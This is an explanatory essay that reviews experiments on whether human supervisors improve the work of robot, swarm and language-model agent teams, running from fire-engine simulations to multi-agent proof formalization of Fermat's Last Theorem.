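
These experiments come closer to a fair comparison than the Coordinators exercises, because the same program searched with and without a person. But they ran on a one-gigahertz computer. A modern machine could do an hour of that search in a few minutes, while the person would think no faster. The researchers also turned some human insights into software. While building a tool to help users move pieces of a protein by hand, they invented a new kind of move that improved the program's own search heuristic. The program then used it without human help to set records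 on the three longest test problems the researchers could find.

### Correcting an agent's plan during a mission

People had much less time to think in the AtomicOrchid trials than in the Coordinators exercises or guided search. AtomicOrchid is a game in which players with smartphones run around a real site, rescuing virtual targets from a spreading radioactive cloud. Each target needs two players with the right combination of roles. Fuel, for example, needs a soldier and a transporter. Commanders at a headquarters can see the whole cloud, while players get only a radiation reading for their own location.

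Ramchurn and colleagues (2016), in *Human–agent collaboration for disaster response*, added a planning agent that paired players and assigned them targets. Commanders who could request plans from it took on a more supervisory role, and their teams completed more tasks and worked more efficiently than teams in which people made all the assignments. Ramchurn and colleagues warned that the same flexibility could lead to poor results if left unchecked. The comparison supports using a planning agent, but doesn't show whether the commanders improved on its plans.

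Later trials bear more directly on that. Fischer, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2017) compared two arrangements over two half-hour games each in *In-the-loop or on-the-loop?*. In the first, the agent sent its plans straight to the players, and headquarters could intervene only by text message. Players followed just 5 of headquarters' 16 instructions about tasks, so the agent was planning almost alone. In the second, commanders could edit each plan and had to approve it before it went out.

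| | Agent sent plans directly | Commanders approved plans first |
|---|---|---|
| Assignments sent | 51 | 39 |
| Assignments both players accepted | 24 | 30 |
| Assignments completed | 21 | 28 |
| Share of targets saved | 71.8% | 70% |

When commanders checked the plans, players completed a much larger share of their assignments but saved no more targets. The checking seems to have reduced wasted instructions, but the higher completion rate may have other causes, because the second version of the game also showed players their assignments on a map and had different players.

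Commanders changed 11 of the agent's 45 assignments. In one case, two players were on their way to a target but had not both pressed the button to accept it, so the agent treated them as free and gave them a new one. A commander saw from the map what they were doing and told the agent to leave them alone. In another game, a commander called the agent's opening plan stupid and replaced three of its four assignments with targets close to the cloud, reasoning that the team should fetch the distant ones first. The team completed only one of the three, and two players "died" in the attempt. Commanders also sometimes approved plans without discussing them and let through changes of partner that the team didn't need.

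Much of the agent's trouble came from treating people as interchangeable. Players followed 21 of 23 assignments that kept an existing pair together, but only half of those that gave them a new partner after a task, and 22% of those that interrupted a task. A commander can allow for this, or an engineer can add a penalty for splitting up a pair. Robots follow assignments whether or not their partners change, so a supervisor of robots would have less to correct.

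These trials provide little evidence about whether experience helps. Ramchurn and colleagues used volunteers because emergency responders were hard to get or too expensive. An experienced commander might have seen the danger in sending players towards the cloud, or might have been even more confident about overruling the agent.

### Allocating work without experience

*Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams* (Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2015) shows how people plan when they are new to the job. In its experiment, 24 people built a Lego model with a robot and a human assistant. The team had to fetch and build eight kits of parts, and the robot could only fetch. Each participant worked once under each of three arrangements: allocating all the work, choosing only their own tasks, or leaving the allocation to the robot's scheduling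 program. The program decided the order of the work in all three.

| Who allocated the work | Time to plan | Time to build |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | 315 seconds | 582 seconds |
| The participant chose their own tasks, the robot allocated the rest | 108 seconds | 564 seconds |
| The robot | 30 seconds | 520 seconds |

Planning and building took 347 seconds less in total when the robot allocated the work than when the participant did. Faster planning accounted for 285 of those seconds and faster building for 62. The participants' plans took about 12% longer to carry out, so their decisions were worse, but their slower planning added over four times as much time.

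Participants also gave themselves 11% or 12% more work than the robot would have given them, although they had a list of how long each worker took to do each task. Gombolay and colleagues link this to the planning fallacy, in which people underestimate how long their own work will take and overestimate how long others will need. In a second experiment, where a human took the robot's place, participants showed no clear tendency to overload themselves. People who chose only their own tasks took on about 11% less than the scheduler would have given them, and people who allocated everything took on about 7% more. Participants may therefore have trusted a human colleague with more of the work than they did a robot.

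A chief who stays at headquarters has no tasks of their own, but might make a related mistake by giving too much work to familiar human crews and too little to the agents. None of these experiments tested that.

The human planners did poorly, though the conditions put them at a disadvantage. The participants were students and young professionals in a single 90-minute session, and each allocated the whole team's work only once. They planned from scratch instead of correcting the robot's plan. Nothing unexpected came up in the problem, and the program had every relevant fact, so human judgement could add little.

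Experienced planners can do better than this. Gombolay and colleagues cite a 2013 study of aircraft carrier decks by Jason Ryan and others, in which veteran operators using their own rules of thumb sometimes produced an efficient plan quickly and beat an optimisation program. A carrier deck fits Kahneman and Klein's conditions, since crews repeat similar operations in the same space and soon see when a plan has caused a jam. An engineer could also ask the veterans to describe their rules of thumb and then program them into the agents.

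### Planning beforehand or deciding on the spot

People did best in these experiments when they set the strategy or had time to explore, and worst when they had to allocate work quickly or overrule a plan during a mission. This is partly because planning beforehand causes no delay, and one piece of strategy can improve many decisions.

Suppose 30 similar decisions come up during a mission, and the chief's judgement would improve each one by 1 point. If the agents ask every time and lose 2 points each time they wait, the mission ends up 30 points worse. Now suppose the chief instead writes a rule the day before, which improves 24 of the decisions by 1 point each but makes the other 6 worse by 2 points each. The mission gains 24 − 12 = 12 points. The gain disappears if the rule is wrong for 10 of the 30, which could easily happen if the earthquake damages a different part of the city than the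 chief planned for.

Maheswaran and colleagues recognized this weakness in their own system. People could not change the strategy once an exercise had begun, even if events proved one of its assumptions wrong, and the researchers listed live changes as a main subject for future work. A team probably needs a person most when an assumption fails, because the software is still carrying out a plan whose reasons no longer hold. The judgment required also resembles those fire commanders make well, such as noticing that a building is about to collapse.

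In the tunnel study by Jiang and colleagues, help from experienced people was more useful than help from novices. This is some evidence that experience matters during a mission, though the study used only one robot. None of the team experiments compared experienced and inexperienced planners on the same problem, so they can't show that experience matters more for strategy than for decisions made during a mission.

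Kahneman and Klein's conditions suggest the opposite, that intuition about strategy should develop more slowly than intuition about small decisions. A supervisor may make dozens of small decisions in a mission and see some of the results within minutes, but gets only one result for the whole strategy, and luck affects it heavily. The developers in Herndon may have planned well because they had time to discuss and had run many simulations, which gave them feedback that real missions rarely provide. A fire chief could prepare for an earthquake in the same way, by trying a strategy 50 times in a simulator and changing it after each failure. The practice would be useful only to the extent that the simulated city and its agents behaved like the real ones.

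## Whether a supervisor still helps when the team is large and time is short

A strategy that the chief writes the day before can guide 100 engines as easily as four. But a larger team requires more decisions during the mission, and the chief has no more time to make them. A chief who improves a small team's results might therefore not help a large team, or might make its results worse.

### Four, six and ten fire engines

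In 2005, Schurr, Marecki and colleagues, in *The Future of Disaster Response*, described an experiment that varied the size of the team. Their system, DEFACTO, connected one person to a team of agents that drove fire engines around a simulated city. Several buildings were on fire at the start, the fires spread to nearby buildings, and the score was the number of buildings saved. The researchers compared four ways of deciding which engine should go to which fire:

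- The agents made every decision.
- The person made every decision.
- Each agent passed on to the person any task that it could not do immediately.
- The agents offered each task to the whole team first, and the person decided only if none of them could take it.

Three people each completed 27 runs of 15 minutes, three for each combination of team size (4, 6 or 10 engines) and arrangement involving a person. Including training, this took each person about nine hours.

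With 4 engines, the agents alone saved about 50 buildings, and people generally helped the team save more. With 10 engines, two of the three participants did worse than the agents alone in all three arrangements that involved a person. The agents alone improved whenever they had more engines, but two participants saved fewer buildings with 6 engines than with 4 when they shared the decisions with the agents, and their results recovered with 10. Some of the same researchers had concluded in an earlier study that human involvement always helped, but Schurr and colleagues now called that conclusion preliminary.

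Three people are too few to show how often this happens. If all four arrangements were equally good, the agents alone would still come first by luck for at least two of the three people about 23% of the time, assuming that the researchers compared everyone with the same agents-alone runs. The fires also started in the same places every time, so participants could learn the scenario. That should have helped them, which makes their losses with 10 engines more surprising and their gains with 4 less impressive. The experiment is reasonable evidence that a well-meaning supervisor can make a team worse, but not that the harm starts at any particular team size.

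The participants also worked from a flat map and a list of tasks. In a separate test, 20 people used the map to assign engines to two burning buildings, and 90 percent changed their assignments after seeing the same scene in three dimensions. Nobody checked whether the second choice was better, but a supervisor's decisions evidently depend a good deal on the display, and a better display might have kept the participants useful with larger teams.

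### Interference and idle engines

A longer analysis of the DEFACTO runs gave two explanations for the poor results with 6 engines. The first is interference, the loss caused when people and agents give the same team members conflicting tasks. For one participant, the researchers counted 231 changes of task with 6 engines, against 54 with 4. Even if those counts cover three whole runs, each engine changed task about every 70 seconds in the larger team, compared with about every 200 seconds in the smaller one.

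Interference can build up even when nobody makes an obviously bad decision. Suppose the agents send engine 2 to the school, and the chief redirects it to the refinery. The school is now short of an engine, so the school's token starts travelling again, and engine 5 leaves the warehouse to take the job. The chief notices the gap at the warehouse and sends engine 2 there instead. Engine 2 has spent the whole time driving, even though each change made sense given the one before it.

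The second explanation is that participants with six engines sent fewer of them to each fire, because having more engines makes it tempting to respond to every fire at once. If a fire needs three engines to stop it spreading, a chief with four engines who sends three to one fire will put it out, while a chief with six who sends two to each of three fires will put out none.

Schurr and colleagues also built a mathematical model in which a person can direct only a limited number of agents, however large the team is. Suppose a fire engine earns 5 points when the agents direct it and 8 when the fire chief does, but the chief can direct only five engines well. With 4 engines, the chief earns 4 × 8 = 32 points and the agents earn 4 × 5 = 20. With 10 engines, the chief still earns only 5 × 8 = 40, while the agents earn 10 × 5 = 50.

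This comparison assumes that the chief's other five engines do nothing. If the agents kept directing them, the team would earn 40 + 25 = 65, which is better than the agents alone. The researchers' model makes the same assumption, because once a person takes control, it counts only the engines that person can handle. Limited attention alone therefore does not make a supervised team worse than an unsupervised one. The harm comes from engines that wait for orders or receive conflicting ones, and better design can reduce both.

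For example, the agents could direct every engine that the chief has not claimed, and leave the chief's assignments alone for a few minutes. This would stop the two sides from undoing each other's work, but it would also stop the agents from correcting the chief's mistakes during that time. RIAACT, the group's later system, addressed this problem by letting agents dispute an order before carrying it out.

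Schurr and colleagues suggested estimating a person's decision quality with a small team, then using the estimate to decide how much control to share with that person in larger teams. This might be misleading, because in their own results people who looked useful with 4 engines could be harmful with 10. A test would need at least two team sizes to measure both how well someone decides and how many engines they can handle.

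### People against algorithms in a swarm

Supervisors of much larger teams cannot assign tasks one robot at a time. Many of these teams are swarms, groups of simple robots that each follow local rules, such as moving away from a neighbour that is too close. A supervisor steers a swarm by changing the rules that some of the robots follow.

*Human-Swarm Interaction* (Kolling, Sycara and colleagues, 2013) compared 32 people with five algorithms on the same task. Simulated robots had to spread out from a base, find sources of information that appeared at random, and stay beside each one long enough to collect its information. About 75 sources appeared in each five-minute mission, and a source lost value whenever no robot was collecting from it. The robots could communicate only over short distances, so they also had to form an unbroken chain back to the base.

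Some participants selected groups of robots with a mouse and told them, for example, to stop, spread out or head for a point. Others placed virtual beacons on the map, and each beacon changed the behaviour of any robot that came near. The table shows the average share of the available information that swarms of 100 robots collected on two of the five maps.

| Who or what controlled the swarm | Map 1 (open space) | Map 4 (rooms and corridors) |
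|---|---|---|
| People selecting robots | 49.0% | 35.4% |
| People placing beacons | 38.4% | 30.3% |
| Algorithm 1: move at random | 64.3% | 29.1% |
| Algorithm 2: move at random, but stop at any source in range | 67.9% | 30.0% |
| Algorithm 3: spread out from walls and other robots, drawn towards sources | 73.3% | 42.1% |
| Algorithm 4: spread out, and call up to ten robots to each source | 75.0% | 40.0% |
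| Algorithm 5: as algorithm 2, but some robots follow the walls | 69.0% | 30.3% |

In open space, robots that bounced around at random easily beat the people. Among rooms and corridors, people who selected robots did slightly better than algorithms 1 and 2, though the difference was not statistically significant, and clearly worse than algorithms 3 and 4. Whether people appear to catch up when the environment gets complicated therefore depends on which algorithm a paper reports.

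Kolling and colleagues used algorithm 2 as their main comparison because it suits open space, so running it among corridors imitates what happens when a team meets conditions its designers did not expect. They also point out that writing a good algorithm is much easier for a simulated task with known rules than for a real disaster. A real team might therefore have nothing as well suited to the building as algorithm 3. This is a fair argument for keeping a supervisor where engineers cannot predict the conditions, but it depends on how well the agents are prepared, which can change.

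The researchers also stress that people adapted better than the algorithms. Those who selected robots kept 72% of their open-space score when they moved to map 4, while algorithm 2 kept 44% and algorithm 3 kept 57%. Algorithm 3 still scored higher than they did on map 4 because it had started from a higher score. The people who selected robots also did worse than an algorithm on map 5, which they had to explore without first seeing a plan of it. They collected 36.5%, and algorithm 4 collected 61.2%.

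Operator skill may have mattered more than any of this. Two experienced operators who had helped design the interface also tried the missions. The one who selected robots collected 72% on map 1, close to the best algorithm, and 60% on map 4 with 100 robots, well above algorithm 3's average of 42.1%. On map 5, the same operator collected 50%, less than algorithm 4. Each result comes from a single mission by one person, and luck in where the sources appeared could explain some of the gap, but the results suggest that students with 25 minutes of practice were far from the best that people can do.

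A bigger limitation is that people replaced the algorithms instead of working with them. Kolling and colleagues deliberately gave participants only basic behaviours, with no automatic way to make robots stop at a source. To copy algorithm 2, a participant using beacons would have had to place a beacon at each source, change it once the robots had finished, and then remove it, which adds up to 225 actions in 300 seconds for 75 sources. With 100 robots, participants gave an average of 39 instructions per mission using beacons and 56 by selecting robots.

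The experiment therefore shows that people do fast, repetitive work worse than software, which few defenders of supervision would deny. A supervisor who could let the robots stop at sources on their own, and step in only when half the swarm was stuck in one room, might outperform every result in the table. Kolling and colleagues proposed a combination of this kind. Cummings and colleagues tested something closer to it, with people redirecting vehicles that were already searching on their own. The best participants found up to 50% more targets, but they had four vehicles rather than 100.

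### The effect of swarm size

Kolling and colleagues varied the number of robots on maps 3 and 4 from 50 to 200. They gave the robots in larger swarms shorter ranges and slower collection, so that every swarm could do about the same total work. This adjustment worked, since the algorithms' scores did not change significantly with swarm size. Any fall in the human scores should then come from the difficulty of controlling more robots.

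People's scores fell when the team grew from 50 robots to 200. The share collected dropped from 37.0% to 31.2% for people who selected robots and from 39.2% to 27.1% for people who placed beacons, while algorithm 4 stayed at about 50%.

Participants gave about as many instructions to larger swarms as to smaller ones, but applied each instruction to more robots, which made their control less precise. With 200 robots, the number of instructions participants gave by selecting robots correlated strongly with their scores (0.79, against 0.11 with 50 robots). Giving more instructions may have raised scores, or more capable participants may have been quicker to give them. With beacons, there was no clear correlation.

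Counting the supervisor's actions would not have revealed the problem, because the supervisor took about the same number of actions at every team size.

### How often to offer a new plan

When software does the planning, the supervisor's workload depends partly on how often the software prompts them. Cummings and colleagues analysed results from nine participants, who were busy 44% of the time on average. Earlier research found that performance in this kind of work can drop sharply once people are busy more than 70% of the time.

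Suppose a supervisor's other duties take up 40% of the mission, and each schedule takes 10 seconds to check. A prompt every 120 seconds keeps the supervisor busy 48% of the time. A prompt every 45 seconds raises that to 62%, and one every 30 seconds raises it to 73%, which is over the threshold.

In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, an earlier analysis of the same experiment, Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) similarly found that rapid replanning could raise people's workload and worsen the results of the whole system. Participants who ignored the prompts and replanned rapidly on their own initiative had more work and got less out of the vehicles. People with negative attitudes to uncrewed aircraft also tended to do worse.

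That analysis weakens the case for supervisors in general, because it covers the people the 50% figure leaves out. An organisation that hires supervisors will get some of each kind unless it selects or trains them.

One remedy is to let people set the pace themselves. Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012), in *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, gave 29 people a dial that let them set the time between prompts from 1 to 360 seconds or turn the prompts off. Each person completed three 15-minute missions, with the dial starting at 30, 45 or 120 seconds. They changed it in 62% of the missions, but usually stayed fairly close to the starting value.

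Missions that started at 30 seconds had the worst results for finding targets and keeping track of them. Overwork does not explain this, because the starting point made no significant difference to how busy people were or how often they opened the planning screen. Frequent prompts may have broken people's concentration even when people ignored them. Each mission also used a different scenario, so small differences in difficulty might have contributed if the researchers always paired the same scenario with the same starting point.

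The dial kept workload steady, which the fixed prompts had not done, but Clare and colleagues found no overall improvement in performance from it. In both experiments, people generally would not wait the full 120 seconds before looking for a new plan, perhaps because they were bored.

### When a later command works better

In their model of the harm from waiting, built for the Fridays, Scerri and colleagues assumed that a delay never helps. In some swarms a delay does help, because a command disturbs the robots and they need time to settle before the next one. Researchers call this neglect benevolence. It differs from neglect tolerance, an older term for how long a person can ignore a robot before its performance declines.

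Suppose a column of fire engines is halfway down a narrow street when the chief decides to send them to the river instead. If the chief gives the order immediately, the engines have to reverse out one by one and reach the river in ten minutes. If the chief waits two minutes, the engines clear the street first and need only five more minutes, so they arrive after seven.

Swarms can behave like this because the robots have to agree with one another. In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (2012), Walker, Nunnally and colleagues had 21 people steer 40 simulated robots around an open area by broadcasting a direction. Each robot misread the direction by a random amount. Every two seconds, it adjusted its course to the average of its own and its neighbours' directions.

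If three robots that can all sense each other misread an order by 50 degrees to the left, 20 to the right and 45 to the right, one round of averaging leaves all three only 5 degrees off. In a group of 40, where each robot senses only those nearby, agreement takes many more rounds. Each new order brings new errors and restarts the averaging, so a supervisor who keeps correcting the swarm may prevent it from ever reaching agreement.

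Participants had to find 40 targets, each of which counted only if at least six robots detected it at once, so a scattered swarm was of little use. In one condition, commands took effect immediately. In another, messages took 10 seconds each way, so participants saw the effect of a command 20 seconds after giving it. In the third, the delay remained but the display predicted where each robot would be. Connectivity in the table measures how well the robots were linked to their neighbours.

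| | No delay | Delay | Delay with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands per mission | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
| Connectivity | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |
| Targets found | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |

The delay made people give fewer commands, and the swarm held together better. Walker and colleagues take this as evidence of neglect benevolence, but the evidence is indirect. People facing a delay found significantly fewer targets, so the tighter swarm did not improve the mission. The condition with predictions is more encouraging, because people gave about a third fewer commands than they did without a delay and did not find significantly fewer targets. With only 21 participants, though, the experiment could easily have missed a small drop in targets found.

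The effect itself is better established. *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014) defined it formally, proved that it exists for a class of systems whose motion follows linear equations, and gave a method for calculating the best moment for a command. The paper argues that people have a limited ability to estimate that moment, so software could help them. *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015) found that people could learn to come close to the best timing, and that they did better when the display showed the robots' progress towards agreement.

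If software can calculate the best moment, the supervisor only has to choose the command. A chief could order the engines to the river and let the agents wait to carry out the order until the column had cleared the street. This would prevent the harm a supervisor causes through poor timing, but it would not improve the decision to send the engines to the river.

How far the finding applies to other teams depends on how long they take to adjust to a new plan. The four vehicles in the experiment by Cummings and colleagues could agree on a new division of ten tasks in less than a second, so their planning recovered almost immediately. Fire engines also agree quickly, but they take minutes to drive anywhere, and the repeated changes of task in DEFACTO did harm by wasting driving time.

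Supervisors also need to recognise whether the team is doing well before they can tell whether to leave it alone. In *Autonomy Spectrum and Performance Perception Issues in Swarm Supervisory Control*, Coppin and Legras (2012) studied people supervising a swarm of uncrewed aircraft that patrolled an area and pursued targets. The supervisors could choose how much to leave to the swarm for each part of the job. Cummings and colleagues cite the work as another case in which people and software did better together, at least in pursuing targets. But Coppin and Legras found that supervisors could misjudge how well the swarm was doing.

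A supervisor can understandably mistake a swarm's normal behaviour for failure. A swarm that is still settling can look disorganised just before it comes together, and a good patrol may leave a visible gap because another aircraft is due there in a minute. If the supervisor steps in at either point, the new command causes real disorder, which may seem to confirm that the swarm needed help.

### One person and a hundred robots

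Neglect tolerance gives a rough limit on how many robots one person can look after individually. If a robot needs 10 seconds of attention and can then work alone for 90, one person can keep 10 robots going. For one person to look after 100 in the same way, each robot would have to work alone for 990 seconds, or 16.5 minutes. In 2013, Kolling and colleagues wrote that existing methods generally reached tens of robots per person at most.

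Supervisors have since gone well beyond that by giving orders to groups and leaving the details to software, as commanders of about 100 robots did in the DARPA exercises. Those exercises showed that one person can manage that many robots, but they did not show whether the robots perform better with a human supervisor.

Manageable workload and better results did not go together in either the swarm study or the study with the dial. A supervisor can add nothing even when the workload is comfortable, and one who is overloaded for ten minutes can still save the mission with a single order.

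As a team grows, even a supervisor who decides well contributes a smaller share of its results. Suppose each engine flags a decision every 20 minutes on average, and the chief takes one minute on average to handle it. Flags arrive at random, so some have to wait for the chief. As in the earlier fire example, the chief's decision is worth 8 points and the agents' is worth 5, and each minute of waiting subtracts 0.5. The table shows what happens if every flag goes to the chief.

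| Engines | Flags per minute | Average time to an answer | Average value of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.25 minutes | 7.4 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 2 minutes | 7.0 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 5 minutes | 5.5 |
| 18 | 0.9 | 10 minutes | 3.0 |
| 20 | 1.0 | keeps growing | keeps falling |

The chief goes from useful to harmful when the team grows from 16 engines to 18, although the chief's judgement has not changed. The times come from a standard formula for queues. If the chief can handle one flag a minute, the average time to an answer, in minutes, is 1 ÷ (1 − flags per minute). This time rises slowly at first, then very steeply as the chief runs out of spare time.

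The team can avoid the collapse by sending the chief only some of the flags. With these figures, the best rate is about 0.6 a minute, which is what 12 engines produce. Each answer then takes 2.5 minutes and gains 1.75 points over the agents' own choice, so the chief adds about 1.05 points a minute. For 12 engines, that is 35% more than the agents would earn alone from the flagged decisions, but for 100 engines, which flag five decisions a minute, it is only 4% more.

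An experiment with 100 robots would need very many missions to detect a gain of 4%, so a supervisor could help a large team even if no experiment showed it. The 4% gain is also for a team that chooses at random which decisions to flag for the chief. If the team could find enough decisions where the chief is better by 10 points instead of 3, the best rate would rise to nearly 0.8 a minute. The chief would then add about 6 points a minute, or 24%, even with 100 engines.

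## Whether language-model agents can supply the judgement that heuristics lacked

In 2004, the alternative to a human supervisor was a fixed rule, such as the one for passing tokens between fire engines. Such a rule could account for solvents in the warehouse only if an engineer had anticipated them. A language-model agent can read a message about the solvents and change the plan. A supervisor today may therefore have to make better decisions than agents that share some of the knowledge that used to give people an advantage over fixed rules.

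### How a lead agent runs a team

*Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes a lead agent that delegates programming work to teammates, who work in parallel and coordinate with each other. If such a team dispatched fire engines, the lead would read reports from across the city, divide the work by district, and instruct each teammate in ordinary sentences. If a teammate reported that the school fire was out and two engines were free, the lead could send them elsewhere. It could also split a job that had proved too large or drop one that was going badly.

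A cheaper model can also do the work and consult a stronger one only when it needs guidance. The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* reports figures from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, for a programming test called SWE-bench Pro. With about one consultation per task, the cheaper model reached about 92% of the stronger model's solo performance at 63% of the cost. This closely resembles the 2004 design, with a model in place of the person. In the more usual arrangement, the stronger model plans and cheaper ones do the work. On a web research test, a team arranged this way reached 96% of the stronger model's solo performance at 46% of the cost. Neither test compared a model's guidance with a person's.

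A language-model lead could make the chief unnecessary even if the chief still decides better. In the earlier example with no deadline, the chief's decision was worth 8, or 6 after the loss from waiting. If a lead agent's decision is worth 7 and takes 12 seconds, the same loss of 0.5 a minute leaves 6.9, so the team should ask the lead. The chief's decision would have to be worth more than 8.9 to justify the wait. Several copies of the lead could also work at once, which would shorten the queue that made the chief harmful to a team of 18 engines.

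### Which human advantages a language model could remove

General knowledge is the human advantage that language models are most likely to match. A fire chief knows that solvents burn fiercely and that a burst water main empties the hydrants, and a language model can learn both facts from text. Current agents can also read chat messages, which only the supervisors could use in the 2012 experiment by Cummings and colleagues. But agents still need someone to write a fact down or a sensor to record it, so a chief who smells gas at the scene has an advantage until the chief mentions it.

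Language models could also help in situations that no engineer planned for. If a warehouse fire burned for too long, a lead agent might check the water pressure even though nobody had written a rule for that. But identifying a possible exception is easier than judging whether it matters, as the bail judges' overrides showed.

Part of the human advantage in 2012 seemed to come from dividing the problem. A lead agent can also divide a city into districts. Instead of comparing millions of plans itself, it can give each district to an exact solver, like the one in Martin and colleagues' clustering method, and focus on where to draw the boundaries.

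A model leading an agent team has limited knowledge of what the owners want. It can read a written policy, but if the policy omits something the owners care about, the model has to guess, as a human supervisor would.

### Experiments with artificial coordinators

If language models have good judgement about coordination, putting one in charge of a team should improve the team's results. *Leadership as Coordination Control* (Kwak, 2026) tested this on teams of three agents. The agents first answered a question independently, and the majority answer served as the baseline. Another copy of the same model, acting as coordinator, then read the answers, wrote unrestricted guidance to each agent, and decided whether to continue. The final answer was again the majority answer.

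Kwak ran this with three models on four sets of questions, three times each. The table shows how much the coordinator changed the share of correct answers, in percentage points.

| Questions | gpt-oss-120b | llama-4-scout | gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and reasoning | −0.7 | −1.0 | −6.7 |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | −0.3 | +3.0 | −5.7 |
| Judging social behaviour | +0.3 | +2.7 | −8.3 |
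| A mixture of all three | −0.7 | +3.1 | −6.7 |

Only the four losses with gemma were statistically significant. With gpt-oss, the agents usually agreed already, and the coordinator stopped almost at once. With gemma, the coordinator persuaded the agents to abandon correct answers.

Kwak explains such results by how often a coordinator repairs a wrong majority and how often it spoils a right one. On the social questions, gemma's first vote was right 38.7% of the time. The coordinator repaired 1.6% of the wrong majorities, which gained 0.613 × 0.016, or about 1 percentage point. It spoiled 24.1% of the right ones, which lost 0.387 × 0.241, or about 9.3 points. The net effect is the 8.3-point loss in the table.

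Kwak also tested fixed rules for running the discussion, based on theories of leadership. The most successful rule mainly reopened the discussion when the agents disagreed. Coordination clearly helped only with llama on social questions, where this rule scored 8.7 points above the first vote. It also scored 6 points above the free-form coordinator, a language model that used its own judgement about when to intervene.

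Even that rule rarely helped. Across all the questions, it corrected 14.0% of wrong majorities and overturned 4.1% of right ones, so it should help only when the first vote is wrong more than about 23% of the time. The same calculation applies to human supervisors, who have fewer errors to correct and more good decisions to overturn as the agents improve.

Agents could sometimes correct their own errors by discussing the problem. On hard competition mathematics, llama agents that only held a discussion corrected 41% of their wrong majority answers, compared with 28% under the rule. For gemma agents, the figures were 76% and 39%. A coordinator that does better than a vote may therefore still do worse than letting the agents talk to each other.

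Kwak's experiment is good evidence that appointing a coordinator does not in itself improve a team, but weak evidence about what a more capable lead could do with work that needs dividing. The three agents answered the same question, so they had no jobs to divide and no shared resources, such as fire engines, to compete for. The coordinator was a copy of the agents, so it had no information or ability that they lacked, unlike a fire chief who knows about the solvents. The models were also well behind the best ones available in late 2026.

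In *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026) had a researcher, an analyst, a writer, a critic and a manager, all agents, produce business reports on 43 gaming laptops from product listings and customer reviews. The team wrote two reports on each laptop, with the same models in the same roles. The manager could reject a colleague's work and demand changes up to twice for one report, but could only comment for the other.

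Five language models scored the reports from 1 to 5. Reports from teams whose manager could only comment scored 4.72 for usefulness, against 4.62 for the others (p = 0.009), and also scored higher for clarity (p = 0.030). Their overall score was higher for 28 laptops, lower for 14 and the same for one. Giving the manager a veto increased the number of tokens (the units of text a model processes) by 51.5%.

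A tenth of a point is a small difference, and language models rather than human readers gave the scores. But Agachan and colleagues found that the difference arose during revision. Before revision, the drafts written under a manager with a veto were indistinguishable from the other team's reports on measures such as hedging. The finished reports used 53% more hedging words, such as "may" and "could", and each round of revision was associated with a 0.14-point drop in clarity. The writers seem to have responded to criticism by making their claims vaguer.

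Agachan and colleagues conclude that a manager's authority improves the work when the manager can check it, and harms it when the manager can only give an opinion. Their experiment supports the claim of harm better than the claim of improvement. Both kinds of team scored about 4.5 on the checkable part of each report, the laptop's specifications, so there was little room for a veto to improve it.

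Other evidence on hierarchy is mixed. Agachan and colleagues cite one study in which teams without a hierarchy did better on commonsense and social questions, and another in which layered teams did better on reading comprehension and multi-step questions. They also cite an experiment in which an AI manager improved the performance of human workers just by communicating with them. An AI manager may be more useful to people than to copies of itself, because people know different things and lose track of each other's work.

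None of these experiments included a human coordinator, but they affect which baseline a human should be compared with. If a lead agent makes a team worse, researchers should compare the human supervisor with the team without its lead, because a badly led team is too easy to beat.

### Fermat's Last Theorem, with and without a researcher

The most direct test would be to give the same project to the same agents twice, once with a person steering them and once without. The closest example so far is a pair of mathematics projects at Anthropic, although the company did not design them as a controlled comparison.

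Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a 129-page proof in 1995. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* announced the first complete version that a computer had checked, written in Lean, a programming language for proofs. Dozens of agents produced it in 11 days in August, proving about 29,500 smaller theorems and writing 13 million lines of code.

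Their first attempts had failed. The agents made early progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. Columbia University's DAPLab adds in *Prove2Me* (2026) that they duplicated each other's work. The team succeeded after people moved it to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a shared map of which theorems depend on which. Any agent could split a theorem into smaller ones, and the others could look up which were ready to work on.

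During the successful run described in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the researcher Tianyi Peng occasionally told the agents what to prioritize. He told them to "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon" and named a different piece of the proof as a high priority. According to the paper, people also offered encouragement but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal. The agents wrote the intermediate statements, chose what to work on, and checked each other's statements before anyone tried to prove them. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma, and another caught the mistake by working through a case that the first had only argued about.

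For the second run, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, gave 1,000 agents the same theorem, without Prove2Me and without a researcher to steer them. One agent led and the other 999 helped. They finished in 28.7 hours, used a third as many output tokens as the first run, and produced a proof one-seventh as long.

| | August run | 1,000-agent run |
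|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal | People | People |
| Who chose the main milestones | The agents | People, who listed 59 |
| Who organised the shared work | People, by moving the team to Prove2Me | The lead agent, in a database that people supplied |
| Who set priorities during the run | The agents, with occasional instructions from a researcher | The lead agent |
| Model | Comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | An early Claude Fable 5.2 |
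| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |

### What the lead agent decided

The Russian technology site iXBT (2026) reports in *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* that the lead set up five database tables in the first 10 minutes. The tables were for assigning jobs, posting plans, sharing notes, tracking smaller tasks and recording finished work. The lead then divided the helpers into groups of 16 or 17, one for each of the 60 statements they had to prove.

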